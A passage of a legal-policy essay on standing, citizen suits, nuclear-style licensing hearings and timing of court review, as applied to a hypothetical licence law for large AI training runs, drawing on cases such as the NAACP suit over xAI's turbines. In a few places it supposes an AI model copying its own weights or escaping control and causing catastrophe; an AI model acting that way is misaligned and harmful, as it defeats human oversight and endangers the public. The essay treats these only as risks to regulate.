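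### A document that nobody published

Federal courts sometimes treat a lack of information as an injury. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters challenged the commission's decision that a pro-Israel lobbying organisation was not a "political committee", a status that would have required it to disclose its donors and spending. The Supreme Court let the voters sue because they wanted the information to help them evaluate candidates, even though millions of other voters lacked it too. This is the closest the Court has come to letting people sue over an injury everybody shares.

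The example licence law requires the agency to publish every application, so it might create a similar right. The expert had the weakest claims of the three under the ordinary test, but she is the best placed here because she studies AI systems for a living and could explain exactly how she would use a developer's description of its model, its data and its predicted capabilities. The resident and the safety group's member would also like to read it, but they would have to explain how they would use it.

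*TransUnion* may have narrowed the *Akins* rule. The government had argued that Ramirez's class suffered this kind of injury because TransUnion sent them required information in the wrong format. Kavanaugh replied that they had received the information, that the earlier cases involved laws entitling the whole public to information, and that a person must show some "downstream consequences" of not having it. The example licence law is a public disclosure law, like those in the earlier cases. The expert could show downstream consequences if she had a research project that depended on the applications. Relying on a general wish to be informed would be riskier.

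The D.C. Circuit had already reached different results on who can sue in two 2016 decisions, both called *Friends of Animals v. Jewell*. In one, the government had missed a deadline for deciding whether to protect two species of tortoise. The animal welfare group could not sue over missing information, because the duty to publish would arise only after the government decided. In the other, the government had let people keep and hunt three species of antelope without individual permits. The group could sue, because the law required officials to publish every permit application, and without a permit requirement there were no applications to publish, but it lost on the merits.

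Applied to AI, the tortoise case covers a developer that has neither applied for a licence nor started training. No duty to publish anything exists yet, so the expert has lost nothing. The antelope case covers an agency that exempts a developer from the licence requirement. The expert could then argue, before anyone had applied, that the exemption had deprived her of an application she would have read. This is probably the earliest that any of the three objectors could get into federal court.

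A missing risk assessment is a weaker basis for claiming injury, because the law requiring it may not be meant to inform the public. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit ruled against a privacy organisation that wanted to read a privacy assessment that a federal commission had failed to prepare before collecting voters' data. The court reasoned that the law was meant to protect the people whose data the government was collecting, not to inform privacy campaigners. A developer would argue that an AI risk assessment is likewise meant to make models safer, not to inform experts. Congress could prevent this argument by stating in the law that the assessment is meant to inform the public.

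If the expert won because she lacked information, the judge could order somebody to give her the application, but would not necessarily be able to stop the training run. If the agency had wrongly exempted the developer, however, cancelling the exemption would make the run illegal until the developer got a licence, which might help her much more than the application would.

### When a company starts without a permit

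The example licence law leaves it to the government to stop an unlicensed run. The Clean Air Act's citizen suit clause, by contrast, lets private people sue anyone who "proposes to construct" a major source of pollution without a required permit, as well as anyone who has already built one. A similar clause for AI would let people sue before a run began.

The best modern test of such a suit involves an AI company. In 2024 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and now belongs to SpaceX, opened a data centre in Memphis powered by on-site gas turbines. It started under a permit exemption for equipment that stays in place for up to 364 days. Its first permit application covered 15 turbines, but campaigners counted as many as 35, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice in June 2025 that it would sue. xAI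 later removed 20 of the turbines and got permits for the other 15, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reported. It may have had reasons other than the threatened suit. The dispute at that site ended without a court ruling.

xAI then did much the same thing ten miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the state line, where it put turbines on trailers to power a second data centre, Colossus 2. Mississippi's environmental department had written in July 2025 that it understood the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary", and it required no air permits. Earthjustice, one of the NAACP's law firms, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* that the nearest homes are half a mile from the site and an elementary school is a mile away.

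The NAACP sued on 14 April 2026, when at least 27 turbines were on the site. It alleged that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. According to the complaint, if xAI had applied for a permit, the plant's size would have required regulators to determine the best available pollution controls, and xAI would have had to use them for as long as the plant ran. In May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop while the case continues. In its brief, written with Earthjustice, the NAACP pointed out that under Mississippi's rules a later permit does not excuse a company for building without one.

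xAI replied that the turbines were mobile and so needed no permit, that the NAACP could not sue, and that the citizen suit clause was unconstitutional. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, because the data centre mattered to national security. The department also argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had used its discretion to reject the NAACP's legal theory, and that decisions about enforcement belong to the executive branch, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* (2026).

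Judge Debra Brown ruled against the government on 19 October, although she let it stay in the case. She wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the Act, as Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reported. She considered the national security argument irrelevant. On 30 October she also rejected all of xAI's arguments. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), she held that the turbines were not mobile sources under the state's rules and that the NAACP had standing under the Act. She also wrote that people who bring citizen suits "sue on their own behalf, in their own name", so they are not taking over the President's job. This directly answers the worry in *TransUnion*, at least for claimants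 who have an injury.

The rulings let the case go ahead but did not decide whether xAI had broken the law. Brown refused to dismiss the case 177 days after the NAACP asked for an injunction, but she had still not ruled on that request. Meanwhile the plant grew, and Mississippi Today reported 69 turbines there in October. The company said in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). If this had been the example training run, the developer would have finished it long before the judge's first ruling.

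The suit is the most useful precedent for the resident, whose complaint is almost identical. People who live near turbines breathe the emissions, and a permit requirement that limits emissions protects their interest in clean air. The precedent does not help someone who objects to the model itself, because the NAACP's claim does not depend on what Grok can do. The NAACP would have the same claim if the turbines powered a cement works. The claim also might not delay a training run. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the 11,600 chips in the example would need about 17 megawatts, a small fraction of the 495 megawatts that the first 27 turbines could supply. A developer could find that much power elsewhere.

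In a separate case, Mississippi residents are suing xAI for nuisance, negligence and emotional distress, without relying on the permit rules. MLex's *Mississippi residents' defends US claims over xAI data center plant* (2026) quotes their argument that the benefits of AI are "a sideshow". The neighbours' injury therefore does not depend on a permit requirement. The requirement does simplify the case, because the judge has to decide whether the company needed a permit and had one, not whether the pollution was unreasonable.

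Courts have also limited how early a citizen suit can come. In a 2008 case, opponents of a coal-fired power plant in Texas sued under the Clean Air Act before the company had built it. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called it a "case of first impression", meaning that no court had settled the point. It held that the Act's "proposes to construct" clause does not reach a company that already has a permit or is in the process of getting one. Under a similar AI clause, a developer could end the suit by applying for a licence. That might satisfy an outsider who wanted the agency to review the run, but one who wanted to prevent it would again have to wait for the agency's decision.

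Such suits can work when a company has skipped a required step altogether. In *Southern Alliance for Clean Energy et al v. Duke Energy Carolinas, LLC* (Western District of North Carolina, 2008), environmental groups sued in July over an 800-megawatt coal unit that Duke was building without a required review of its hazardous emissions. The judge ruled for them that December and ordered Duke to go through the review, but Duke still finished the unit.

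### When the agency does nothing

If the licence law had no citizen suit clause, an outsider who discovered an unlicensed run would have to ask the agency to stop it. If the agency refused or did not answer, she could try to sue it, but the Supreme Court has made this very difficult.

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death in Texas and Oklahoma asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for lethal injection. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency, like a prosecutor, has to choose how to use limited staff, and that it is not using its power against anybody when it does nothing. Congress can override the presumption by giving the agency rules to follow. It did so for the Federal Election Commission,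 which is why the voters in *Akins* could challenge the commission's refusal to act.

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups claimed that the Bureau of Land Management had failed to protect wild land in Utah from off-road vehicles, though the bureau had not formally refused anything. The justices unanimously held that a court can order an agency to act only when the law requires a specific action. The law required the bureau to keep the land suitable for preservation as wilderness but let it choose how, so the judges could not supervise its progress.

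The wording of a licence law would therefore matter a great deal. A duty to protect the public from dangerous training runs would be as useless to an outsider as the duty in Utah. A duty to publish safety rules by 1 January would be specific, and if the agency missed the deadline, a judge could order it to publish the rules but could not decide what they say. The 90-day deadline in the example law is also specific, but it starts only when somebody applies. A command that the agency "shall" stop unlicensed runs might not be enough, because the immigration laws in *United States v. Texas* contained similar commands about arrests and the states still lacked standing to enforce them.

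An outsider could also petition the agency to write a stricter rule, such as one with a lower threshold. Courts can review an agency's refusal to make a rule, as the Supreme Court did in the climate case Massachusetts v. EPA, but the petitioner still needs an injury. This process would be too slow to stop a particular run.

The NAACP avoided these problems by suing xAI. Mississippi had decided that the company needed no permit, and a suit to reverse that decision would have run into the same reluctance by courts to second-guess enforcement. The Justice Department argued that the judge should still defer to the federal government's inaction because it was a decision. She declined because Congress had written the citizen suit clause for this situation. For someone who expects the licensing agency to be weak or friendly to the industry, a right to sue the developer is more useful than a right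 to sue the agency.

### The developer can go first

A developer would have none of these difficulties. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), drug makers challenged a rule requiring them to print a drug's generic name every time the brand name appeared on a label, before the government had enforced it against anyone. The Supreme Court let them sue because the dispute was about what the statute meant, and waiting would not make that any clearer. Had they waited, the companies would have had to replace their labels and destroy printed stock, or ignore the rule and risk prosecution.

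An AI developer could make the same argument on the day the licence rules took effect, because it would have to wait up to 90 days before each run or risk a penalty. If it was renting the 11,600 chips at $2 an hour each and had no other use for them, the wait would cost about $50 million. It would not need to apply for a licence or train anything before arguing that the agency had set the threshold lower than the statute allowed.

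A developer could not challenge every requirement so early. On the day it decided *Abbott*, the Court held that cosmetics companies had sued too soon over a rule letting officials inspect their factories, because nobody yet knew how the officials would use it. A developer objecting to a vague requirement, such as "adequate" security for model weights, would probably have to wait until the agency had applied it to somebody.

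Some of the difference between the developer and the outsider is easy to defend. A judge can see, without predicting anything, that a licence requirement will cost the developer money. The developer must also either obey or break the law while it waits, and it seems unfair to make a company commit an offence to find out whether a rule is valid.

Scalia gave a more ambitious defence in a 1983 article, nine years before he wrote *Lujan*. He argued that courts exist to protect individuals and minorities from the majority, which can look after itself through elections. On this view, the developer needs a judge because it is one company facing the government, while people who want stricter rules can vote for candidates who support them.

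When Congress has already passed a licence law, an outsider who sues over an unlicensed run wants that law carried out. If the agency ignores the run, the majority's own decision goes unenforced. Cass Sunstein, in *What's Standing After Lujan?* (1992), argued that nothing in the text or history of Article III justifies treating the people a law protects so much worse than the people it regulates, and that Congress should be able to decide who may sue.

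This difference in who can sue also affects how an agency behaves. Officials choosing between a threshold of 10^25 and one of 10^27 would know that developers could sue over the lower number at once, and that hardly anybody could sue over the higher one. Even officials with no sympathy for the industry would have a reason to choose the higher number to avoid litigation. A threshold set too high can also be harder to correct than one set too low. A developer that wins its case after a year has lost time and money, but if an outsider turns out to have been right about a dangerous model, the harm may be impossible to undo.

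If everyone could sue, some people would use that right to delay every run, including safe ones. A better answer to the agency's bias is to let people sue over a missing licence if an unlicensed run would foreseeably hurt them. A judge could decide such a case without weighing the model's danger, just as Brown could decide whether the turbines were mobile without studying asthma.

A rival developer waiting for a decision on its own licence application would need no special help to sue, because it would lose ground to a company that started training illegally. Courts have long let a business sue when a competitor gains an advantage by escaping a rule meant to protect that business, and *Lujan* itself cites such a case. The rival would have a definite financial loss and plenty of lawyers. But it would be suing in order to train its own model first, and it could drop the case as soon as its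 licence arrived.

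## Who can take part once a developer applies?

Once a developer applies under the example licence law, the outsider can read its plans, but the law gives her no way to respond to them. Congress could add a way to do so. The obvious model is nuclear licensing, where people have objected to rare but catastrophic risks at public hearings since the 1950s.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American reactors, uranium plants and nuclear waste storage sites. The Atomic Energy Act requires it to hold a hearing at the request of "any person whose interest may be affected" and to admit that person as a party. A party can present evidence and appeal, which someone who only submits a comment cannot do.

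### How to get into a reactor hearing

The period for requesting a hearing begins when the commission publishes a notice of the application. According to *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), for notices from 3 December 2026 the period is 60 days in the most complex cases, 45 days for most licence renewals and amendments, and 30 days for the simplest changes.

To take part in a nuclear licensing case, an outsider must show standing and plead at least one "contention", a specific objection to the application. A licensing board rules on both. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Streamlining the NRC's Contested Hearing Process* describes the board's members as independent legal and technical judges. If the board admits any contention, it holds a hearing on it. The losing side can ask the commissioners to review the result and then petition a federal appeals court.

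The boards use the courts' three-part test for standing, but they presume that anyone who lives within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor has standing. Those people don't have to estimate the chance of an accident or explain how the radiation would reach them. In 2009 a company that wanted to build a reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland argued that the courts had become too strict about standing for the boards to keep this presumption. The commission kept it, reasoning that people who live that close face a realistic threat if radioactive material escapes. For smaller sources of radiation, boards use shorter distances or ask people to explain how the radiation would reach them.

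In 2010, about 17 million people lived within 50 miles of Indian Point, a nuclear plant north of New York City that has since closed. Any of them could have relied on the presumption. So the nuclear rules can work for a risk that millions of people share, as long as there is a boundary that leaves other people outside it.

Contentions are usually harder. The outsider must identify the part of the application that is wrong, explain why it matters to the decision, and support her objection with facts or expert opinion. She can't use the hearing to argue that the commission's regulations are too weak.

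In an AI hearing on these terms, a challenger who argued only that "this model may be dangerous" would fail. She might be admitted if she pointed out that the application has no plan for testing whether the model can copy its own weights, provided the licensing rules required one. If the plan covered only the finished model, she would need an expert to explain why the developer should also test earlier checkpoints.

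Gayed reported that the commission expects about 15 proceedings a year to attract hearing requests. It expects to grant requests in about 60% of them, and it expects about a third to reach a hearing on the evidence.

### What the commission changed

A 2025 executive order told the commission to rewrite its regulations and streamline its hearings. The Federal Register's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025) made the first procedural changes, removing provisions that mostly duplicated other rules and did not affect who could join a hearing.

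The important rule came out on 3 November 2026. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) says that it did not change the requirements for standing, but that outsiders must now identify the legal requirement behind each contention and say whether the application omits something or deals with it inadequately. After public comments, the commission dropped a plan to make outsiders argue the merits before the board had decided whether to admit them. It also dropped a proposed ban on non-lawyers representing organisations, which would have hurt small ones.

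The timing of the hearing also changed, which may matter more to outsiders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) explained that under the old rules, the hearing on the evidence generally waited until the commission's staff had finished their review. It now normally starts as soon as the board admits a contention. An outsider may therefore have to prove her case without the staff's finished analysis, which could have been her best evidence. She can still raise new contentions later, but after a set date (262 days from the notice in the most complex cases), she has to meet the much stricter test for reopening a closed record.

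A hearing held only before licensing would work poorly for AI, because the most useful evidence about a model appears during training. If a checkpoint turns out to be far better at hacking than the developer predicted, the agency will already have granted the licence and the hearing will be over. For some reactors, nuclear law provides a second, limited chance to request a hearing after construction and before operation. An AI law could similarly pause a training run when the model exceeds its predicted abilities and let the parties return to the licensing board.

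### A place at the hearing is not standing in court

Article III limits courts but not agencies, so an agency can hear from someone whom a court would turn away. In *Gettman v. DEA* (2002), a campaigner and the magazine *High Times* had asked the Drug Enforcement Administration to loosen the legal controls on marijuana, under a statute that let any interested party make such a request. The agency refused, and the D.C. Circuit held that their right to petition the agency did not give them standing to challenge the refusal in court.

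An agency can also be stricter than a court about who may take part. In *Envirocare of Utah v. NRC* (1999), a company that disposed of radioactive waste tried to join the licensing proceedings of two competitors. The commission refused because the Atomic Energy Act does not protect companies from competition, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. Courts often let competitors sue, so an agency could exclude a rival AI developer from a licensing hearing even if the developer would have standing in court.

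*Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) made the refusal much more serious. The commission had given Interim Storage Partners a 40-year licence to store spent nuclear fuel in Andrews County, Texas, far from the reactors that had produced it. The state objected, as did Fasken Land and Minerals, a local company with oil and gas interests. According to the law firm Goldberg Segalla, they argued that federal law allows temporary storage only at reactor sites or federally owned facilities.

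Fasken asked to join the licensing proceeding, but the commission rejected its contentions and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision. Texas never asked to join, but sent in comments on the environmental review and a separate letter of protest. Both then challenged the licence in the Fifth Circuit, which found that they had standing, agreed with them about the law and cancelled the licence.

The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three without deciding whether the licence was legal. It decided the case under the Hobbs Act, which lets a "party aggrieved" by the commission's licensing decision challenge it in an appeals court. Justice Kavanaugh, for the majority, held that only the applicant and people whom the commission has admitted to the proceeding are parties, so sending comments was not enough. Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue* sets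 out his comparison with the Administrative Procedure Act, passed four years earlier, which lets an aggrieved "person" sue. He inferred that Congress had chosen a narrower word on purpose. The Atomic Energy Act also requires the commission to admit an affected "person" as a "party", which suggests that someone becomes a party only on admission.

The Fifth Circuit had relied on an exception for agencies that act beyond their powers, which four other appeals courts did not accept. Kavanaugh said that any such exception was extremely narrow and unavailable to people who had another way into court. Texas could have asked to join the proceeding and, if the commission had refused, asked a court to review the refusal, as Fasken had done without success.

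Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He thought a nuclear waste site in the middle of an oilfield plainly aggrieved both challengers, and they had participated enough to count as parties. The Regulatory Review's *A Merits Non-Dodge* (2025) says he treated the majority's reading as box-checking. He would also have held the licence unlawful.

Kavanaugh's reading fits the words of the two statutes better, but it leaves the commission with a good deal of control over who can challenge its decisions, because the commission writes the rules on admission. A court can correct a refusal that breaks those rules, but the rules may be demanding and the deadlines short. Even Texas, which has plenty of lawyers, lost its chance to challenge the commission because it hadn't filed the right document years earlier.

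The Hobbs Act covers only certain agencies, and Congress would have to choose whether to extend it to AI licences. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which would apply to the example licence law as it stands, an outsider with an injury could challenge a licence without having been a party to any earlier proceeding. If Congress added a nuclear-style hearing and also limited court review to parties, she could end up worse off than with no hearing. If the hearing board rejected her contentions, she could not challenge the licence in court unless she got the rejection overturned. Even if the board admitted her and she could argue her case there, she would still need to satisfy Article III before a judge could hear her appeal.

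### The neighbours and the warm lakes

*Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) offers a way around having to prove that a catastrophe is likely. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped total compensation for a nuclear accident at $560 million. An environmental group, a labour union and 40 people living near two planned Duke Power plants in the Carolinas argued that the cap was unconstitutional, because a bad accident could do far more damage and leave victims unpaid.

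The Supreme Court found that the neighbours had standing, even though the plants weren't finished and no accident had happened, because the plants' normal operation would release small amounts of radiation and heat two lakes that people used for recreation. The lower court had found a substantial likelihood that Duke could not complete and run the plants without the liability cap, relying partly on what nuclear companies had told Congress when they asked for it. The cap would therefore lead to these harms, and striking it down would probably prevent them.

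Duke's side suggested that the government might have built the plants itself if private companies had pulled out. Chief Justice Warren Burger replied that claimants do not have to disprove every hypothetical alternative. He also rejected the argument that the injury had to match the legal claim, so the neighbours could rely on the harm from warm water while arguing that accident victims might go unpaid.

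They then lost. Six justices upheld the cap, and the other three agreed only with the result because they thought the Court should never have reached the question. Justice John Paul Stevens found the chain linking the cap to the lakes "too delicate" and thought the majority had in effect issued an advisory opinion. He may have been right about the motive, since the nuclear industry needed to know whether the cap was valid, and it is easier for a court to grant standing to a claimant who will lose anyway.

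The resident near the data centre could try the same thing. She is exposed to generator fumes, but she wants to argue that the agency ignored the risk that someone would steal the model. She faces three obstacles.

The first is causation. The Carolina plants might not have existed without the cap, but the data centre would probably go on serving customers without the licence. Because that is an ordinary business, Burger's answer about hypothetical alternatives would not help her much. Her case would be stronger if the developer had told investors or local officials, as companies do when they want planning permission, that it was building the site to train its next model and would not build it otherwise.

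Standing is also "not dispensed in gross", which means that an injury from one thing does not entitle a claimant to challenge everything else. In *Lewis v. Casey* (1996), Arizona prisoners proved that prisons had failed to help illiterate inmates with their legal papers. The Supreme Court held that this did not justify an order that also covered Spanish speakers or prisoners in lockdown.

This rule limits the resident's choice of remedy more than her choice of argument. If cancelling the licence would stop the fumes, she can ask a judge to cancel it and argue that the agency overlooked theft, just as the Carolina neighbours could argue about compensation. But she has no standing to ask the judge to make the developer guard the weights better, because that would not reduce the fumes. The tactic therefore works only for someone who wants to stop the run. The resident also can't use the fumes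 to challenge the training licence if they result from a separate air permit instead.

Someone who claims that an agency broke a statute must normally have an interest that the statute arguably protects. Duke Power's neighbours avoided this requirement because they relied on the Constitution. The developer would say that Congress wrote the licence law to prevent disasters with AI models, and that other laws deal with noise and fumes.

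The Supreme Court has applied this test loosely. In *Match-E-Be-Nash-She-Wish Band of Pottawatomi Indians v. Patchak* (2012), a Michigan man objected to a casino near his home because of traffic, crime and the loss of the area's rural character. He argued that the government could not acquire the land for the tribe because the tribe had not been under federal jurisdiction in 1934, an argument unrelated to the harms he complained of. Eight justices let him sue, reasoning that officials acquire land for tribes with its eventual use in mind, so neighbours affected by that use are natural challengers. In 2014, Congress passed a law to end his case.

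The resident could use *Patchak*, the casino case, if the licence law required the agency to consider the data centre as well as the model, for example the data centre's power supply or physical security. If the law covered only what the model can do, *Patchak* would be a much weaker precedent.

### The three objectors at a licensing board

If Congress added the nuclear hearing clause to the example licence law, with the same rules on contentions, the resident would have the easiest time with standing. She couldn't rely on a 50-mile presumption, because a data centre does not leak radiation, but she could describe the noise and fumes in a sworn statement. Nuclear boards also let a neighbour who has standing raise any contention that would bring her relief if she won, even if it is unrelated to the harm that gave her standing. She could therefore try the Duke Power tactic before the board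 as well as in court. She would find it harder to identify a flaw in the developer's several hundred pages about machine learning.

The safety group's member might be able to do that, but she lives in another state and faces the same danger as everybody else. Under the nuclear rules, a group can appear on behalf of a member if it names her and she agrees, so groups that oppose reactors look for members who live nearby. An AI safety group could do the same, since one member living two miles from the data centre would help it take part more than 100,000 members elsewhere.

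The nuclear rules suit the expert better than the standing test in court does. A board has discretion to admit someone who lacks standing, mainly if she would help it get the facts right, but only when another person has already won a hearing. If the board turned her down, she could still write the sworn statement that supports the resident's contention.

The three would do best together, since the resident could supply the address, the expert the argument and the group the money. They would need a lot of money. Gayed reported the commission's estimates that applicants, objectors and the agency will spend a total of $46.5 million a year on contested cases, or about $3 million for each of the 15 expected proceedings.

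If the run's opponents won before the board, the developer could appeal. If they lost, they would have to persuade an appeals court that at least one of them had standing, and the court would reexamine whether the run had caused the fumes.

### What could replace 50 miles?

Distance is a good test for reactors because radioactive material usually thins out as it travels. It is a weaker test for AI models. A stolen model is a file, and every copy works as well as the original. A model that escapes control might reach a poorly protected server in Singapore before it affects the house across the road.

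The closest substitute is probably exposure through computer systems. The developer in *Certified Safe* has to predict its model's abilities at successive checkpoints. If it predicted that the model could break into a certain kind of hospital software, a board could presume that hospitals using that software had an interest in the application. Like the alfalfa farmers within range of the bees, the hospitals would be connected to the developer by a known route. Hugging Face could add that OpenAI's agents had already reached it by such a route.

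This would let a great many hospitals take part, but the example of Indian Point, with 17 million people around it, suggests that a large number need not matter. As in the tyre case, it would be harder to settle how much danger the new model would add to what existing models already pose. Developers would also have an incentive to predict few dangerous abilities, because they would then face few objectors. The agency would therefore have to let outsiders challenge the prediction, or base the presumption on its own tests of earlier models.

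Congress could also name the groups entitled to take part. Nuclear rules already exempt a state, local government or tribe from proving standing before the board when the proposed reactor is inside its borders. For AI, the state containing the data centre may have no more at stake than any other, so Congress might admit every state, along with the operators of power grids, water systems and banks. Those operators could often show losses from a past attack, which would also help them establish standing in court. A state would have a weaker claim to standing there, because *United States v. Texas* makes it doubtful that being a state is enough.

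No such list helps much with the disaster the safety group's member fears most, a model that escapes control and kills everyone, because the whole population would be at risk. A board could still admit her, since Article III does not bind it, but a federal court would probably call her complaint a generalised grievance.

The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing on an application to build a reactor even if nobody objects, so that someone other than the agency's staff examines the staff's work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the procedure, but the requirement remains. A similar hearing on every large training run would make officials answer questions about catastrophe without anyone having to prove that a catastrophe would harm them personally. But if no outsider had joined the hearing, and Congress had limited court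 review to parties, the developer would be the only party outside the government that could appeal.

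## Does licensing bring court review forward or delay it?

Licensing does both. It would give outsiders an official decision to challenge, which they lack today. But courts usually wait until an agency has finished deciding, and under the example licence law the developer can start training as soon as the agency grants the licence. A 100-day run would normally be over long before a judge ruled.

### What a licence adds to a lawsuit

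The nonprofits suing in San Francisco had to choose their own defendants and legal theory, and they are asking a judge to decide how capable an AI model should be allowed to be. Someone challenging a licence would instead sue the agency over a dated decision. The agency would have to give the court its record, meaning the documents it relied on, and the judge would normally decide the case from that record without a trial.

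Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the judge could also measure the decision against the licence law and the agency's own reasons. If the law required a plan for protecting the model's weights and the record contained none, the challenger could win on that point without proving that theft was likely, although she would still need to show a personal injury to get into court.

Licensing may also delay lawsuits that people can already bring. Judges sometimes pause a case when an expert agency has power over the same question, a practice called primary jurisdiction. A neighbour who sued a developer for nuisance might have to wait while the agency considered the developer's licence application.

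### When is a decision ready for a judge?

The usual test for final agency action comes from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The Fish and Wildlife Service had concluded that a federal water project in Oregon and California threatened two endangered fish species, and wanted more water kept in the reservoirs. Ranchers and irrigation districts sued because they would get less water. The government argued that the service had only advised another agency.

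The Supreme Court held that an action is final if the agency has finished deciding and the result determines someone's rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. The advice met this test because it protected the water project from liability for killing the fish only if the project followed the service's conditions.

Under the example licence law, the licence issued on day 90 would pass this test, but a staff memo recommending approval on day 40 would not. An agency can sometimes make a final decision before anybody applies. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Supreme Court let a peat-mining company challenge a formal finding that its land contained federally protected wetlands, partly because a finding of no wetlands would have protected the owner from government enforcement for five years.

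An AI agency might similarly assure a developer in writing that a run of 9 × 10^25 operations needed no licence. That letter could be final, so an outsider with an injury could challenge it without waiting for a licence application. She would have to learn of the letter on her own, though, because the example law requires the agency to publish only applications.

The dispute must also be ripe, meaning developed far enough for a court to decide. In *Ohio Forestry Association v. Sierra Club* (1998), an environmental group challenged a plan that made 126,000 acres of a national forest available for logging. The plan did not itself authorise any logging. The Forest Service first had to choose a site, study the effects and let people object. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the suit was premature, because the group could sue later over a particular sale, the plan might change, and a judge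 would understand the dispute better once there was a specific site to consider.

An outsider who wanted to challenge the AI agency's general rules would probably also have to wait. If a rule required developers to test only finished models, for example, she could not challenge it until the agency licensed a run under it, although a developer could immediately challenge a rule that cost it money.

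This makes less sense for training than for logging. The Court relied on the group having time to sue before the trees came down, and an outsider to a training run may not have that time. Justice Breyer's opinion also contains an exception that would help her. Someone injured by the lack of a required environmental study can sue as soon as the agency fails to do it, because the claim "can never get riper". She should likewise be able to sue over a missing comment period or risk study under a licence law, if she has a concrete interest at stake.

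Some agencies hear appeals of their own decisions, and the exhaustion rule requires a challenger to use those appeals before going to court. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court held that in cases under the APA, an agency can insist on an internal appeal only if its regulations require one and it suspends the decision in the meantime. This would help the outsider, since the AI agency would have to either let her go straight to court or stop the run while it heard her appeal.

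Congress can replace these rules, and it often does so by sending every challenge to an appeals court and setting a short deadline, such as the Hobbs Act's 60 days. Skipping the trial court saves a lot of time, but someone who learned on day 61 that the agency had overlooked a danger would usually be too late. The ordinary limit under the APA is six years, and in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the clock starts only when the claimant is injured.

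### Pipelines built while the agency reconsidered

These rules can combine badly, as they do under the Natural Gas Act. To build an interstate gas pipeline, a company needs a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which also lets it take private land by compulsory purchase. Anyone who objects must ask FERC to reconsider (a "rehearing") before going to court. If FERC does not act within 30 days, the objector may treat the request as denied and sue.

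FERC avoided the deadline by issuing "tolling orders", which granted rehearing only to give itself more time. The certificate stayed in force, so the company could keep building, but the objectors could not sue. According to Courthouse News, landowners sought rehearing in 39 pipeline cases over 12 years, and FERC issued a tolling order in every one.

In February 2017 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the Atlantic Sunrise project, which included a new pipeline across Pennsylvania. Homeowners and environmental groups asked for rehearing. In March FERC issued a tolling order, which gave it more time to decide their request. It allowed construction to start in September and rejected their arguments in December, 306 days after approving the project. Gas was flowing by October 2018. In a separate opinion in *Allegheny Def. Project v. Fed. Energy Regulatory Comm'n* in 2019,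 D.C. Circuit Judge Millett called this a "Kafkaesque regime", in which a decision was final enough for the company to build on but not for the homeowners to challenge.

The full D.C. Circuit ended the practice in June 2020. According to Justia's summary of *Allegheny Defense Project v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2020), the court held that a tolling order does not count as acting on a request, so objectors can sue after 30 days. The decision overturned a precedent about fifty years old (Campbell, 2023).

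The homeowners still lost because the judges found that FERC had enough evidence of a need for the pipeline, so an earlier ruling would probably not have saved their land. The Spire STL pipeline, which supplies the St. Louis area, is a better example of the effect of delayed review. The D.C. Circuit cancelled its certificate in 2021 because FERC had relied too heavily on a contract between the pipeline company and its own affiliate. But the pipeline had been running since 2019, and by then people depended on it for heating. FERC gave it a temporary certificate and then, in December 2022, a new permanent one, so the pipeline never closed.

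*Allegheny* also left FERC free to let construction begin during the 30 days, as Akin Gump's *DC Circuit Ends FERC's Use of Tolling Orders to Delay Judicial Review* discussed. Three weeks earlier, however, FERC had issued Order 871, a regulation that stopped it from authorising construction while certain rehearing requests were pending.

The regulation lasted five years. An industry association asked FERC to repeal it in April 2025, after President Trump declared an energy emergency. FERC waived it that June and repealed it in October. Public Citizen and other groups objected, but FERC rejected their arguments in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It said rising demand for gas and electricity made a possible five-month delay too risky, and that objectors could still ask FERC or a court for a stay, an order suspending the certificate. The law firm King & Spalding, in *FERC Removal Restrictions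 on Natural Gas Project Construction* (2025), told clients that the repeal would help supply power to AI data centres.

The groups replied that neither FERC nor the courts had ever granted such a stay to people affected by a pipeline, apart from four that FERC issued automatically under a policy protecting landowners. FERC did not directly dispute this, but said stays were rare because few requests deserved one, and pointed to a recent case in which it had used the landowner policy again. Objectors can therefore get to court sooner than in 2017, but the company can again start building before a judge has reviewed the case.

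If Congress copied the Natural Gas Act's rehearing requirement into an AI licence law, the outsider would lose the protection of *Darby*. She would have to ask the agency to reconsider before she could sue, while the developer trained its model. Even a 30-day wait would take up nearly a third of the run.

### A 100-day run and a 17-month appeal

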